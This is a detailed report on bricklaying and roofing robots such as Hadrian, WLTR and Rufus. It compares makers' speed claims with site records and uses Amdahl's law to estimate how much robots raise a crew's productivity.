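Two or three people run a Hadrian. Their work includes approving the plan, surveying and preparing the site, supervising the machine and fixing problems, according to FBR. Electronics360 reports a minimum of two people, an operator and the telehandler driver. After the robot finishes, other trades do the remaining work, such as putting on the roof and rendering the walls.

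Hadrian's best-documented site job was building five four-bedroom houses at Wellard in Western Australia, which FBR finished in November 2022. According to World Construction Network's *Constructing the future*, the machine laid 20,235 blocks and wasted less than 1 percent of them. That is equivalent, by the article's count, to about 113,000 standard bricks, or about 5.6 bricks per block.

In 2018 Reber reported that Hadrian would lay up to 1,000 "standard brick equivalents" an hour, which by that ratio is about 180 blocks of the Wellard kind. In later years the machine ran at about 300 blocks an hour, so it has beaten the promised rate in a test.

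The later targets are further from being met. FBR says the current design can lay up to 500 blocks an hour, or about 120 square metres with the largest blocks. In a 2023 test it laid just over 300 an hour, which the American Ceramic Society's *Mobile block laying machine offers new approach to streamlined construction* describes as a sustained rate with US-format blocks. A later upgrade raised the claimed maximum to 360 blocks, which heise online's *Construction robot Hadrian can now lay 360 bricks per hour* calls bricks. The article adds that the machine was significantly slower when it built a more complex wall on its own.

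In October 2025 the newest Hadrian went through its factory acceptance test, a trial at FBR's premises before a machine goes out to work. It laid 751 blocks at more than 285 an hour, FBR (2025) reported. It had a stiffer laying head and a better system for moving blocks down the boom, partly as a result of lessons from the American programme. FBR then tried large clay blocks from Wienerberger. The machine built a test structure in one hour and 21 minutes, including nine minutes of delays, according to FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report*. Its rate of about 36 square metres an hour was a company record.

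The figure is more useful than a peak rate because it includes delays. However, the structure was smaller than 50 square metres and was built at a site FBR controls, with FBR's engineers on hand. A house also has more openings and interruptions than a test wall.

Hadrian's total output is small for a machine that fast. FBR's *See what Hadrian X® made possible* reports a total of 137,038 blocks and 11,788 square metres, which is about 330 hours of work at the record rate. That is enough blocks for about 34 Wellard-sized houses. FBR expects one machine to eventually build up to 150 homes a year.

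### WLTR: an arm that moves along the floor

WLTR, pronounced "Walter", is a large robot arm on a mobile base that stands on the floor slab beside the wall. It weighs 2.5 tonnes and builds up to 3.5 metres high, so it can reach the top of a normal storey without scaffolding. Someone has to bring the blocks within the arm's reach. The arm grips a compatible block and places it according to the digital plan. CzechTrade's *Robot Replaces Bricklayer* says the robot can use foam adhesive or thin-layer mortar, and that an operator controls it from a tablet.

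Much of the engineering went into the block and the gripper. TU Wien, the Vienna technical university that hosted a demonstration, says the robot has a specially developed gripper and that the brickmaker Wienerberger has adapted its range of bricks for the robot. Unlike Monumental, KM Robotics therefore doesn't have to handle whatever brick a builder chooses, but its machine is tied to Wienerberger's products.

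The robot uses sensors and lasers to locate each block and measure the wall, and it can detect damaged blocks before laying them, according to InternetUA's *У Франції розробили робота-муляра, здатного звести 60 квадратних метрів стіни за день* (2026). Handling variation by rejecting bad blocks, rather than by adjusting the mortar beneath them, works only if most blocks are good.

The robot still needs operators and support staff, according to El Imparcial's *Francia prueba un robot albañil que puede levantar hasta 60 metros cuadrados* (2026). Wienerberger (2021) presents this as a promotion from bricklayer to trained operator. The company says WLTR can take over as much as 90 to 95 percent of the planned work steps on suitable projects, according to trend's *Wienerberger expandiert mit Robotik in Italien* (2026). ELVAC, which assembles the robot, says in *We are assembling the WLTR masonry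 robot* (2025) that it outperforms a team of bricklayers on long, straight walls.

Claims about WLTR's speed vary widely. When the robot started its first British job, 27 houses in Durham, London Build Expo's *Robot brickie builds Durham houses* (2025) repeated a claim that it could lay up to 200 square metres a day, ten times what a skilled person lays. TU Wien gives a maximum of 10 square metres an hour, so laying 200 would take at least 20 hours. The French trial's figure of up to 60 square metres a day is much more plausible, because it requires only 7.5 square metres an hour over an eight-hour shift.

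SOLID's *Robotik am Bau* reports that the Austrian builder PORR is using the bricklaying robot WLTR on an apartment project in Kladno, near Prague, where it lays blocks weighing up to 52 kg and averages 7.5 square metres an hour. Wienerberger Austria had earlier given an average of 5 to 6 square metres an hour in a press release, according to zi-online's *Wienerberger presents brick robot WLTR for the first time in Austria*.

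According to SOLID's headline, the robot is no faster than a mason, while TU Wien equates an hour of the robot's work with a bricklayer's whole day. The comparisons are probably based on different kinds of masonry. Masons lay about ten square metres a day with small bricks, but they cover more wall with large, light blocks, particularly if they have a crane. The SOLID comparison may also include time for moving and setting up the 2.5-tonne machine. A time study of the robot and a mason building the same wall would show how their speeds compare.

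PORR is using the Kladno project to test how the WLTR robot performs on a real site, Build Australia reports. The company had to change how it planned the project, with designers, structural engineers, the client's representatives and the site team working together more closely. Before the robot arrives, they have to solve more of the small problems that a mason would normally solve at the wall.

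### The speeds in one unit

The table converts the figures to square metres of wall per hour, assuming an eight-hour shift for daily figures. A square metre of wall takes 59 bricks in Britain and 73 in the United States. American blocks have a standard face of 8 by 16 inches. For other Hadrian blocks, the conversion uses the average face area from FBR's lifetime total, about 0.086 square metres.

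| Who or what | Figure as given | Square metres per hour | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, face brick | 500 bricks a day | 1 | common estimate |
| Mason, concrete block | 125 to 160 blocks a day | 1.3 to 1.7 | handbook average |
| SAM, Poff Federal Building | about 3,000 bricks a day | 5 | site record |
| WLTR, Austria | 5 to 6 m² an hour | 5 to 6 | maker's average |
| WLTR, Kladno | 7.5 m² an hour | 7.5 | site average |
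| WLTR, Durham | up to 200 m² a day | 25 | claim |
| Hadrian, 2018 | 1,000 brick equivalents an hour | 15 | promise |
| Hadrian, 2023 | just over 300 blocks an hour | 25 | maker's test |
| Hadrian, October 2025 | more than 285 blocks an hour | 25 | factory test |
| Hadrian, October 2025, large clay blocks | 36 m² an hour | 36 | factory test |
| Hadrian, design maximum | 500 blocks an hour | 120 | claim |

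Monumental isn't in the table because it hasn't published a laying rate.

The two site records for robots are surprisingly close, at 5 square metres an hour for SAM and 7.5 for WLTR, even though WLTR lays large blocks. SAM placed a brick about every ten seconds. A square metre of wall takes 8 to 16 clay blocks of the usual sizes, so WLTR placed one every 30 to 60 seconds. Some of that difference is because swinging 52 kg into position takes longer than setting a 2 kg brick. The much higher Hadrian figures all come from tests or promises, and a site record would probably be lower.

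The table gives only laying rates, which are a poor guide to how much a machine builds in a year. The 12 WLTR machines have together completed more than 55,000 square metres, according to company figures reported by InternetUA. At the Kladno average, that is about 7,300 hours of laying, or 600 hours per machine, equivalent to about 15 full-time weeks. The company's first prototype dates from 2021, although most of the machines are newer. Some of the remaining time went on moving between sites, setting up, repairs and waiting for other trades, which a faster arm would not shorten.

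AMOVEO, a builder in the state of Victoria, signed a contract with FBR in early 2026 to buy at least 5,400 square metres of wall over 24 months (FBR, 2026). A Hadrian working at its record rate could lay that much wall in 150 hours.

### Which machines are working in late 2026

WLTR is the most widely used of the four by area built. It worked on 62 sites in seven European countries in the first nine months of 2026, according to *trend*. InternetUA gives a total of more than 100 projects, so perhaps half or more of them took place in 2026. CzechTrade reported earlier that there were nine machines, and that WLTR had built nearly 10,000 square metres of wall in the Czech Republic in a single year. In France, the robot is still being tested at a site near Paris that imitates building-site conditions. Wienerberger plans to offer it in France and Italy from 2027.

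Monumental is also working regularly in the Netherlands and Britain. Its largest known project is a neighbourhood in the Groningen region with 112 homes and a hotel, which it is building with two Dutch contractors, Madata.GR reports. Some of the homes are for families displaced by earthquakes. If the robots complete the brickwork, the project will roughly double the number of homes they have built.

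Hadrian is operational but had no regular paid work building walls by the end of August 2026. FBR had sent one machine to Florida for a demonstration programme, with plans for five to ten houses, and brought it back to Western Australia when its temporary import permission ran out. The company was overhauling it for paid work, while the newer machine, used in the October 2025 test, was due to go to Victoria. In February, FBR's *2026 Strategic Milestones and Path to Commercial Scalability* (2026) set a target of paid walls for at least 20 homes during the year. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026), dated 31 August, still listed paid wall-building in both Australian states as a goal, and the company's accounts for the year to June show no income from that work.

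It is unclear whether any SAMs are still laying bricks. The best-described jobs date from the 2010s, and there seems to be no recent public count of SAMs at work.

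## How roofing robots work and what they leave undone

Roofers have far fewer robots to choose from than bricklayers do. Only one, Rufus, made by the Brooklyn start-up Renovate Robotics, appears to have shingled real houses. In theory, its job is easier than a bricklaying robot's because it doesn't have to handle mortar. Most of the difficulty is in getting the robot onto the roof, keeping it there and moving it around.

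### Why a roof is harder to work on than a wall

Bricklaying robots work beside the wall, from the ground, a floor slab or a scaffold, but a roofing robot usually has to stand on the sloping surface it is covering. American roofers give a roof's slope as inches of rise per 12 inches of horizontal distance, so a 12/12 roof is at 45 degrees. On a 30-degree slope, half of a machine's weight pulls it down the roof, and at 45 degrees about 70 percent does. For friction alone to hold the machine, the coefficient of friction must be at least 0.58 at 30 degrees and 1.0 at 45. Rubber might grip well enough at 30 degrees on a clean, dry roof, but dust and loose grit from shingles make it slip.

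Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Learning Slope-Adaptive Whole-Body Locomotion for Humanoid Robots in Roofing Construction* that human roofers crouch, kneel and lean, and that each change of posture alters their balance. They also list wind, heat, glare and dust among the hazards. Heat probably affects a robot less than a person, but wind can push it and glare can obscure a camera's view.

Roofing jobs are also short. SAM laid bricks for about 83 days at the Poff Federal Building, so a slow first day hardly mattered. A crew typically reroofs an ordinary house in a day or two, and a robot may need a new set-up for each slope. The first Rufus weighed about 300 pounds (Gray, 2023, *Robotics in Roofing*), too much for a couple of roofers to carry up a ladder. Breakdowns are more serious too, because once the crew has stripped the old shingles, only the underlayment keeps rain out, and the job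 can't wait several days for a technician.

The shape of the roof also matters. A plain gable roof consists of two rectangles. Hips, valleys and dormers divide a roof into triangles and other awkward shapes, where the courses are short and many end in an angled cut.

### Treads, drones and legs

Patel and colleagues, students at Carnegie Mellon University, built a robot on treads in about 2013 or 2014, judging by their references. It drove sideways across a roof, following white lines on the felt. They rejected the idea of moving it with cables, partly because someone would have to climb up and install them. They calculated that the treads would grip at 30 degrees, but the robot's weight pushed the treads sideways and strained the motor shafts, so the team had to lower the test roof to 15 degrees.

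The robot also had trouble picking up shingles. Suction cups peeled off the rough, porous surface, so the students taped steel plates to the backs of the shingles and lifted them with magnets. They used Velcro in place of nails. In the final test the robot laid six shingles in 20 minutes and cut the end pieces to length, but neighbouring shingles were up to two inches out of line. For a redesign, the team recommended putting cables and motors at the edges of the roof, a design similar to the idea it had rejected.

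A drone doesn't need to grip the roof, but it has nothing to brace against when it pushes on a nail gun. In *Nailed It*, Romano, Chen and colleagues (2019) at the University of Michigan fitted a cordless nailer to an eight-rotor drone and tested it on a small mock-up roof. The nailer fired only if its tip stayed pressed against the surface for about half a second. The team therefore had the drone approach at 15 cm a second and aim for a point 24 cm behind the surface, so that the flight controller kept pressing the drone against the roof after contact. On slopes of up to 30 degrees, the drone fired 61 of 64 nails. At 45 degrees it fired none, because the tip slipped and the propellers came too close to the board.

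Many of those nails landed in the wrong place. A nail should go into a strip about 3 cm wide on each shingle. At 30 degrees the nails were consistent, with a vertical spread of 2.9 cm, but they were typically 6.4 cm off target. When the team shifted the aim to compensate, three of the four nails landed in the strip. The fourth was too high, an error that Romano and colleagues associate with wind damage more than with leaks. The drone also needed a person to place each shingle beforehand and a motion-capture system to track its position, and its battery lasted ten minutes.

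In the newest experiment, Liu and Li at the University of Florida recorded a person making roofing movements and trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to copy them on a slope. The physical robot walked uphill, bent down, swung a hammer and held a nail gun near the surface, with average body-position errors of less than 80 mm. It didn't install any shingles. The researchers chose a humanoid because roofing tools and working positions suit the human body, but they acknowledge that a two-legged machine has a high centre of gravity and a significant risk of falling.

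### How Rufus lays shingles

Rufus moves on cables, much as the Carnegie Mellon students recommended. Once the underlayment is down, the crew lays the starter shingles, a strip along the roof's lower edge that seals the joints in the first row of shingles.

The anchors come next. Gray describes five, with one of the cables serving as a safety tether, and compares the arrangement to the overhead cameras in football stadiums. Winches move the robot up, down and sideways between the anchors by winding in some cables and letting out others. The cables also carry the part of the robot's weight that would otherwise pull it off the roof, which is about 210 pounds for a 300-pound robot at 45 degrees. A later version, Rufus V1, can work on slopes of up to 12/12, according to Robotic Gizmos' *Rufus V1 Roofing Robot for Shingle Installation*.

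Renovate's software uses the roof's geometry to plan the position of every shingle and nail. The robot moves along a course, taking each shingle from its hopper, placing it and nailing it. Cameras and computer vision guide the placement. The contractor can review the data afterwards to check the seams and nails. Andy Stulc, who founded the company, told Gray that these records could help settle whether a later problem came from the material or the workmanship.

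The hopper limits how long the robot can run unattended. A square of shingles weighs more than 200 pounds, so carrying a full square would add more than half the robot's weight, and people have to keep bringing shingles. HAX's *Renovate Robotics*, a page from one of the company's investors, describes the design goal as a single operator who monitors and refills the robot. Bryan Boyer's *Renovate Robotics* (2026), a database entry last edited in August, describes a small crew that sets up and reloads it. In 2024, the founders planned to load the robot with a ladder lift, a hoist that roofers already use to raise bundles.

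### What the crew still does

Gray lists tear-off, checking the deck, underlayment and starter shingles as work for people. Roofing Contractor's *Beacon Announces Partnership with Renovate Robotics* (2025) lists tear-off and shingle cutting among Renovate's later plans. Renovate's descriptions of the robot don't mention flashing or ridges, so the table assigns them to the crew.

| Step in replacing a roof | Who does it | Has Renovate announced plans to automate it? |
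|---|---|---|
| Tear-off | crew | yes |
| Checking and repairing the deck | crew | no |
| Underlayment and starter shingles | crew | no |
| Fixing the anchors and cables | crew | no |
| Placing and nailing full shingles on open slopes | robot | already automated |
| Refilling the hopper | crew | partly, with a ladder lift |
| Cutting shingles at edges, in valleys and around pipes | crew | yes |
| Flashing at chimneys, walls, vents and valleys | crew | no |
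| Capping the ridge | crew | no |
| Clean-up | crew | no |

Shingle cutting is probably the most useful of the planned additions. Without it, a roofer has to finish the ends of many courses after the robot, and a hip or valley requires a cut in every course it crosses. The Carnegie Mellon robot could cut shingles, but only straight across.

Trade coverage disagrees on how well Rufus handles irregular roofs. Sheehan (2025), in *The roofing robot helping contractors*, writes that it adjusts automatically to different sizes and shapes. Gray reported earlier that it was most efficient on large roofs with few dormers and would struggle with complicated ones. Both could be partly right. Cables can suit a large or small rectangle if the crew moves the anchors, but a dormer in the middle of the slope is harder because it would block the cables as well as the shingles.

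The crew also has to be on the roof for most of this work. Rufus could reduce the hours people spend near an edge, which matters in a trade with so many fatal falls, but someone still has to climb up to install the robot's safety anchors.

### Testing the speed claims

In a funding announcement, Renovate Robotics said its robot Rufus installed shingles three times as fast as a human roofer and would halve the labour required. The Robot Report's *Renovate Robotics puts Rufus to work on roofs* reports that the company introduced the robot in 2023 with that speed. At the time, the company was testing a prototype indoors on a 400-square-foot roof. In September 2025 Sheehan reported that performance had "nearly quadrupled" since 2023 and that Rufus was 50 percent faster than human installers.

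These claims are inconsistent. If Rufus reached 1.5 times human speed after its speed "nearly quadrupled," it started at about 0.4 times human speed, whether the increase was 3.5-fold or fourfold. The 2023 claim of three times human speed was then seven or eight times too high. If that claim were right, Rufus would have reached almost 12 times human speed by 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the announcement presented a design target of three times as a fact. "Performance" may also cover more than speed, such as reliability, in which case nobody can work out the 2023 speed from the later claim. Even so, the 2025 figure is half of what the company claimed two years earlier.

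The table converts the claims using the estimators' convention of five squares, or 400 shingles, per roofer in an eight-hour day.

| Rufus | Multiple of a human | Squares a day | Time per shingle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as claimed | 3 | 15 | 24 seconds |
| 2023, as the 2025 claim implies | about 0.4 | about 2 | about 3 minutes |
| September 2025, as claimed | 1.5 | 7.5 | 48 seconds |
| Goal for the end of 2025 | 3 | 15 | 24 seconds |

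The implied 2023 rate is close to that of the Carnegie Mellon robot, which took a little over three minutes per shingle, though Rufus also drove nails. Sheehan reported that Renovate planned to double the speed again by the end of 2025, which would have brought Rufus to the rate the company had claimed in 2023. Renovate doesn't appear to have announced whether it met that goal.

These multiples depend on a human rate that the company hasn't specified. An experienced roofer with a nail gun can install more than five squares a day on a large open slope, and the robot's advantage over that roofer would be much smaller. It is also unclear whether the robot's rate includes time spent refilling.

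Renovate's other main claim is that Rufus doubles the output of each crew member. Stulc gave Gray the example of a crew of six that splits into two crews of three, each with a robot, and completes twice as many projects. The arithmetic works if the robot runs at three times human speed, because three roofers and a robot then equal six roofers. At 1.5 times human speed, they equal only 4.5 roofers, or 3.5 if one of the three looks after the robot full time.

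Even the faster robot has to keep working for the example to hold. While a crew of three tears off the old roof, it is half the size of the original crew. The robot can make up the difference only if it lays shingles on one slope while the crew strips another, and only if shingling is at least half of the work on the house. Shingling may well be less than half on a roof with several layers of old shingles, or one with many chimneys and valleys.

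### The field record

Renovate's schedule has slipped several times. In July 2023 the company planned pilot jobs for that autumn. By February 2024 its first real roof was due in the spring, and its robot, Rufus, had worked only in a warehouse (Evans, *Automated Roofing Robot Makes Debut*, 2024). By October 2024 Rufus had completed its first real installations, in New Jersey (Foundamental, *Renovate Robotics*, 2024, an interview with the founders).

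Those jobs provide the best information about Rufus outside the laboratory. The founders said they needed to simplify the set-up and organise their tools better, and that changing light caused problems for the vision system. The company kept its own staff on site to fix whatever went wrong. Set-up took two-thirds less time on the second roof than on the first, but Foundamental doesn't report the hours for either roof.

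On a small roof, setup can use up most of the labour a robot saves. One roofer working at five squares a day needs 16 hours to shingle a ten-square slope. A robot working 1.5 times as fast needs about 10.7 hours. If an operator watches it throughout, it saves just over five hours of labour, but two people fixing anchors and cables for two and a half hours use five of those hours. A faster robot would save much more labour, as would an operator who can cut shingles or install flashing between refills.

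In March 2025 Renovate expected to launch Rufus with contractors in New Jersey and Pennsylvania later that year. HAX reports pilots with initial customers and a plan for contractors to start leasing robots in summer 2025. As of August 2026, Bryan Boyer lists Rufus as an installation service, with leasing still to come. Renovate doesn't appear to have published how many roofs it has completed, or how long a whole roof takes including set-up and refills. Monumental, by comparison, has reported more than 100 homes.

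### Low-slope roofs, tiles and solar panels

Nearly flat commercial roofs should suit machines better, since they are large and a machine can stand on them without cables. Crews there already use self-propelled hot-air welders, which roll along the overlap between two sheets of membrane, heat it and press it closed. A worker positions the welder, sets its speed and temperature and walks beside it, so it is closer to a power tool than to a robot that follows a plan. Gray counts adhesive applicators among the closest things to robots that roofers had in 2023. Renovate has listed low-slope roofs among its later plans, according to Roofing Contractor's *Renovate Robotics Partners with CertainTeed to Innovate Robotic Roofing Technology* (2024).

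Robots are further along at inspecting roofs than at installing them. Drones photograph and measure roofs, and a commercial robot called Roofus, unrelated to Rufus, carries ground-penetrating radar, thermal cameras and laser scanners to assess a roof's condition. Inspecting is easier than shingling because the machine only has to cross the roof and collect data, without carrying heavy materials or pushing hard against anything.

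Liu and Li's example for tiles is a remote-controlled robot that removes asbestos tiles. Remote control suits this job because the main aim is to keep people away from the dust, and the operator can decide what to do about each broken or stuck tile.

Renovate also wants Rufus to install solar shingles and the brackets for ordinary solar panels, but these were still plans in March 2025. Robots already install solar panels, but mainly on solar farms, where long rows of identical frames stand on open ground and a vehicle can carry the panels.

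## Which building tasks suit robots and which do not

Few building sites are as easy for a robot to work on as a solar farm. In BuildForce Canada's *Is robotic technology set to replace skilled construction tradespeople?*, the economist Klayton Goncalves argues that construction robots do well at simple, repetitive tasks in predictable surroundings, and that most site work isn't like that. Goncalves gives building a long, tall brick wall with few architectural features as an example of a task that suits robots.

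### What makes a task suitable

Robots suit repetitive tasks that come in long, uninterrupted runs. Every robot takes time to set up, and a long run spreads that time over more work. Interruptions can slow even repetitive work. A façade with a window every two metres may contain 10,000 identical bricks, but a robot that can't work around openings has to stop at each one and wait for a mason.

Uniform materials suit robots because each piece requires fewer decisions. Monumental had to retrain its vision model for black bricks, and SAM's crew had to rebuild the digital map when the brick size changed. Factories can provide some of this uniformity, for example by grinding clay blocks flat.

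A robot also needs a digital plan that gives a position for every piece. Architects draw most new buildings on a computer, so much of that plan already exists. For an old house, the roofing contractor usually has to measure the roof, and nobody can map any rotten decking until the shingles come off.

How much error a task can tolerate depends partly on whether a later step will cover the work. Render hides a block that sits 2 mm out of line, but face brick stays visible. Tolerance also depends on the damage an error can cause, since a small gap in the flashing may let in water for years before anyone notices.

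A robot also needs adequate support and room to move. SAM's platform was too heavy for the wall's bracing on one job, and a dormer in the middle of a slope would block Rufus's cables.

A task can have all of these features and still not be worth automating if it takes few of the crew's hours. Capping a ridge uses identical pieces in a straight line, but the job is so short on a small house that even a perfect ridge-capping machine would save almost no time.

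Daniel Ahmoye, a partner at McKinsey, told Construction Dive (2026) that he had seen "a lot of positive experimentation" with small robots for marking out plans, drilling, painting and bricklaying. He attributed this to the tasks being repetitive and the robot being able to move around in a controlled environment.

### Scores for bricklaying and roofing

The tables score each step from 1 (a poor fit for a robot) to 5 (a good fit). The scores are judgements based on these features and on what the machines have done so far, so a difference of one point means little.

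| Step in building a wall | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 3 | A robot can mark a plan on a flat slab, but someone has to fit real bricks between real doors and windows |
| Putting up the scaffold | 2 | Hoisting the parts is repetitive, but fixing them to the building varies |
| Carrying bricks and mortar | 4 | Trips are frequent and alike, and small errors do no harm, but the route must stay clear |
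| Laying long straight runs of brick | 4 | Thousands of similar movements fill many hours, but mortar and bricks vary |
| Laying large glued blocks | 5 | Blocks are uniform, joints are thin and render hides small errors |
| Building corners and openings | 3 | The plan fixes every brick, but runs are short and a crooked corner spoils the whole wall |
| Cutting bricks | 2 | Sawing is easy, but the cuts differ and may stay on view |
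| Setting ties, lintels and trays | 1 | There are many kinds of part and few of each, and a hidden mistake lets in water |
| Tooling joints | 3 | Joints run the length of the wall, but the right moment depends on the mortar and the weather |
| Cleaning and covering | 2 | The work is short and varied |

| Step in replacing a roof | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tear-off | 2 | It takes many hours and allows rough handling, but old layers and nails vary and debris slides |
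| Checking and repairing the deck | 1 | Every rotten patch is different and no plan shows where it is |
| Underlayment | 3 | Strips are long and overlaps are generous, but the job is short and wind catches the sheets |
| Carrying shingles | 4 | Bundles are identical, and ladder hoists already lift them |
| Laying full shingles on open slopes | 4 | Pieces are uniform and the deck is flat, but the machine has to get onto the slope |
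| Cutting shingles at edges, in valleys and around pipes | 2 | Angles change and each cut has to match its neighbour |
| Flashing | 1 | Each chimney or wall needs its own bends, and errors cause leaks |
| Capping the ridge | 2 | Pieces are identical, but the job is short and the machine would have to straddle the ridge |
| Clean-up | 2 | Nails scatter over lawns, gutters and flower beds |

Carrying and placing score highest in both trades. The lowest scores mostly go to work where the wall or roof meets something else, such as a window or chimney. Water tends to get in there, so a contractor has good reason to keep the most experienced people on that work.

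On a roof with several old layers, automating tear-off might save more labour than automating shingling, but tear-off scores only 2. Renovate has therefore automated shingling, the step that suits a machine best, though it isn't always the step that takes longest.

These scores can change. When SAM came out, corners would have scored 1 or 2, and Monumental's robots now build them.

### Ten site robots compared with manual work

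The broadest comparison of site robots with manual work, published in 2022, included no robots that lay bricks or shingles. Graduate students at Stanford University and the University of Lima assessed ten robots on 12 projects run by 11 contractors, using data up to early 2021. The robots drilled ceilings, finished drywall, tied reinforcing bars, marked survey points, hauled soil, moved pallets and lifted scaffold parts. Two more scanned buildings or inspected roofs, and one was a wearable frame that supports a worker's arms.

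The students matched each robot company with a contractor and spent nine weeks on plans, budgets, site measurements and interviews. For most cases, at least two students did the analysis independently. The robot makers and contractors supplied the data, and the figures for manual work came from the contractors, so most results compare a robot with a contractor's estimate rather than with a crew doing the same job beside it. Makers with a promising robot also had more reason to take part than makers with a failing one.

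Across ten robots, the work went 2.3 times as fast on average with a robot, but the median was 1.4. Most of the gap comes from CivDot, a wheeled robot that marks survey points on the ground. It was 10.3 times as fast as two surveyors, while the other nine robots averaged about 1.4. The CivDot figure is partly hypothetical, because the students calculated the saving for 600 points and the real project, a pool complex in Copenhagen, needed only 267.

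Costs fell in six cases and rose in four, for an average saving of 13 percent. (The study's conclusion swaps these two counts, but the individual cases support six savings.) The results ranged from an 84 percent saving for CivDot to a 73 percent increase for the wearable frame, whose health benefits for workers the students couldn't price.

Individual cases show what makes a task suitable for a robot more clearly than the averages do. TyBot rides on rails above a concrete deck and ties the reinforcing bars where they cross. On a Louisiana bridge, the students estimated that it would remove 72 percent of the bending over. At a Swiss data centre, where the bars had a more complex layout and columns got in the way, the figure was 33 percent.

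A self-driving loader in Lima cost 13 percent more than a driver, partly because it had only 700 cubic metres of material to haul for a 23-storey apartment building. The maker's usual customers are mines and large earthworks, where there is far more to move and drivers cost more.

Hilti's drilling robot, Jaibot, cut the labour for drilling 10,000 ceiling holes at a health centre in Arizona from 1,840 hours to 437, but the rental still made the job about 6 percent more expensive. Contractors can also avoid most of the drilling by setting inserts in the concrete when they pour it, which would have left the robot about 5 percent of the holes. Prefabricated wall panels could similarly reduce the work available to bricklaying robots.

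Canvas, a drywall-finishing robot, halved the schedule by applying the joint compound in a way that shortened the drying time. This method also wasted 1.5 times as much material. Gluing blocks instead of bedding them in mortar is a similar change of process.

### Why a fast robot speeds up a crew only a little

Suppose a robot speeds up a share *p* of a crew's hours by a factor *s*. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the robot's share shrinks to *p*/*s*. For every hour the crew used to work, it now works

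(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* hours.

Dividing 1 by that number gives the crew's new productivity. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

If a robot does work that used to fill half of a crew's hours, and does it six times as fast, the crew needs 0.5 + 0.083 = 0.583 of its former hours. That makes the crew only 1.7 times as productive. Even an infinitely fast robot would only double the crew's productivity, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before.

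| Share of hours the robot speeds up | Crew productivity, robot 2 times as fast | 6 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (one hour in eight) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.4 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4 | 10 |

Giving a robot more of the crew's tasks usually helps more than making it faster. If a robot takes over tasks that fill half of the crew's hours and does them six times as fast, the crew becomes 1.7 times as productive as it was without the robot. Doubling the robot's speed raises that to 1.85 times, while extending its work to 70 percent of the hours raises it to 2.4 times. This is a good reason for Monumental to work on corners and carrying materials before faster bricklaying.

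One of the student cases shows the same limit on a real roof. At a warehouse in Lima, a drone inspected the roof in 20 minutes instead of eight hours, or 24 times as fast. The students found that the whole job, including coordination and repairs, was only 1.6 times as fast. According to the formula, inspection must have taken up about 39 percent of the original job time.

The formula limits machines that only lift to small productivity gains. Marks and Vi estimated that a mason laying concrete blocks spends an hour a day or less lifting them. If a lift assist eliminated a full hour of lifting from an eight-hour day, the mason would be at most 1.14 times as productive. With half an hour of lifting, the limit would be 1.07. A lift assist therefore has to justify its price in other ways, such as preventing injuries or letting one mason set a block that would normally take two. A laying robot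 also spreads the mortar or glue and sets the block in line, so it takes over a much larger share of the mason's hours.

The factor *s* has to measure people's hours rather than the arm's speed. SAM laid nearly six times as many bricks a day as one mason, but with an assumed crew of four, output per person only about doubled. The robot laid 70 percent of the bricks at the Poff building. If those bricks had accounted for 70 percent of the manual hours, the whole job would have been about 1.6 times as productive. The real gain was probably smaller, because the masons still did the slow parts.

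A slow robot can also save labour. Liftbot, which hoists scaffold parts up a façade, took 78 percent longer than a human chain on a 20-level tower but needed four workers instead of ten. In labour hours, that makes *s* about 1.4. Obayashi, a Japanese contractor, found that its pallet-carrying robots took 50 percent longer than labourers because they were slow to find the materials. Obayashi made up the difference by also running them at night.

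A reasonable case for Rufus is a house where shingling takes half the labor hours and an operator stays with the robot, which works 1.5 times as fast as a roofer. The crew would then be 1.2 times as productive, or 1.07 times if set-up adds a tenth of the job's original hours.

Makers seldom publish the share *p*. Wienerberger claims that WLTR can take over 90 to 95 percent of the planned work steps, but this is a share of steps, which can't stand in for *p*. Placing a hundred blocks and levelling the first course might each count as one step, although they take very different amounts of time.

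### Where robots are spreading faster

Excavation robots have recently moved ahead of those for bricklaying and roofing. Oitzman (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* that Bedrock had excavators working in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab. The machines clear earth, move soil from high ground to low and make rough cuts for other crews to refine. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine calls for a person if it gets stuck. It also stops if someone comes too close, according to the company's account in Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*.

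Eric Cylwik, director of innovation at the contractor Sundt, called the work "super routine" in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* and said it involves much the same task 12 hours a day, seven days a week. One of Bedrock's three projects involves 1.2 million cubic yards of earth, about 1,300 times what the loader in Lima had to move.

Soil is much less uniform than brick, which usually makes work harder for a robot, but excavation makes up for this by tolerating larger errors. A rough cut can be several centimetres out because the next crew will correct it. A bricklaying robot has to work to within a few millimetres, usually without a second pass to correct mistakes.

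Excavation also suits robots because contractors already use a machine for it. Bedrock says it can fit its sensors and computers to an existing excavator in a day, although so far it has deployed only new excavators that it equipped at its headquarters. Bricklayers have no comparable machine to convert, so the whole robot is an extra cost. Contractors also pay more for skilled operators at remote sites, which helps explain why the builder Bechtel has used self-driving excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas.

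Dusty Robotics makes a small machine that prints the floor plan onto the concrete slab, showing the trades where walls and pipes go. Layout marking suits a robot because the slab is flat and often nearly empty, the plan is already digital, and there is nothing heavy to place. The task takes only a small share of a building's total hours, so the formula predicts little saving in labour. But a robot can pay for itself on a short task if mistakes in that task are expensive to fix later. An accurate layout saves other trades from rework, such as moving a misplaced wall.

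Drilling suits a robot because the holes are numerous and similar, and ceilings usually hide them afterwards. Scanning is simpler still, since the robot only has to move around and record what is there. But Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, saved no time on a single scan of two furnished floors with about 50 small rooms in Sweden, because someone first had to guide it through manually. It would do better on a site that needed the same scan every week.

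Funding is another reason for the different speeds. Construction Dive counted nearly $1 billion raised by Bedrock, Gravis Robotics and FieldAI, which make software for construction machines and other robots.

### What the adoption surveys can and cannot tell

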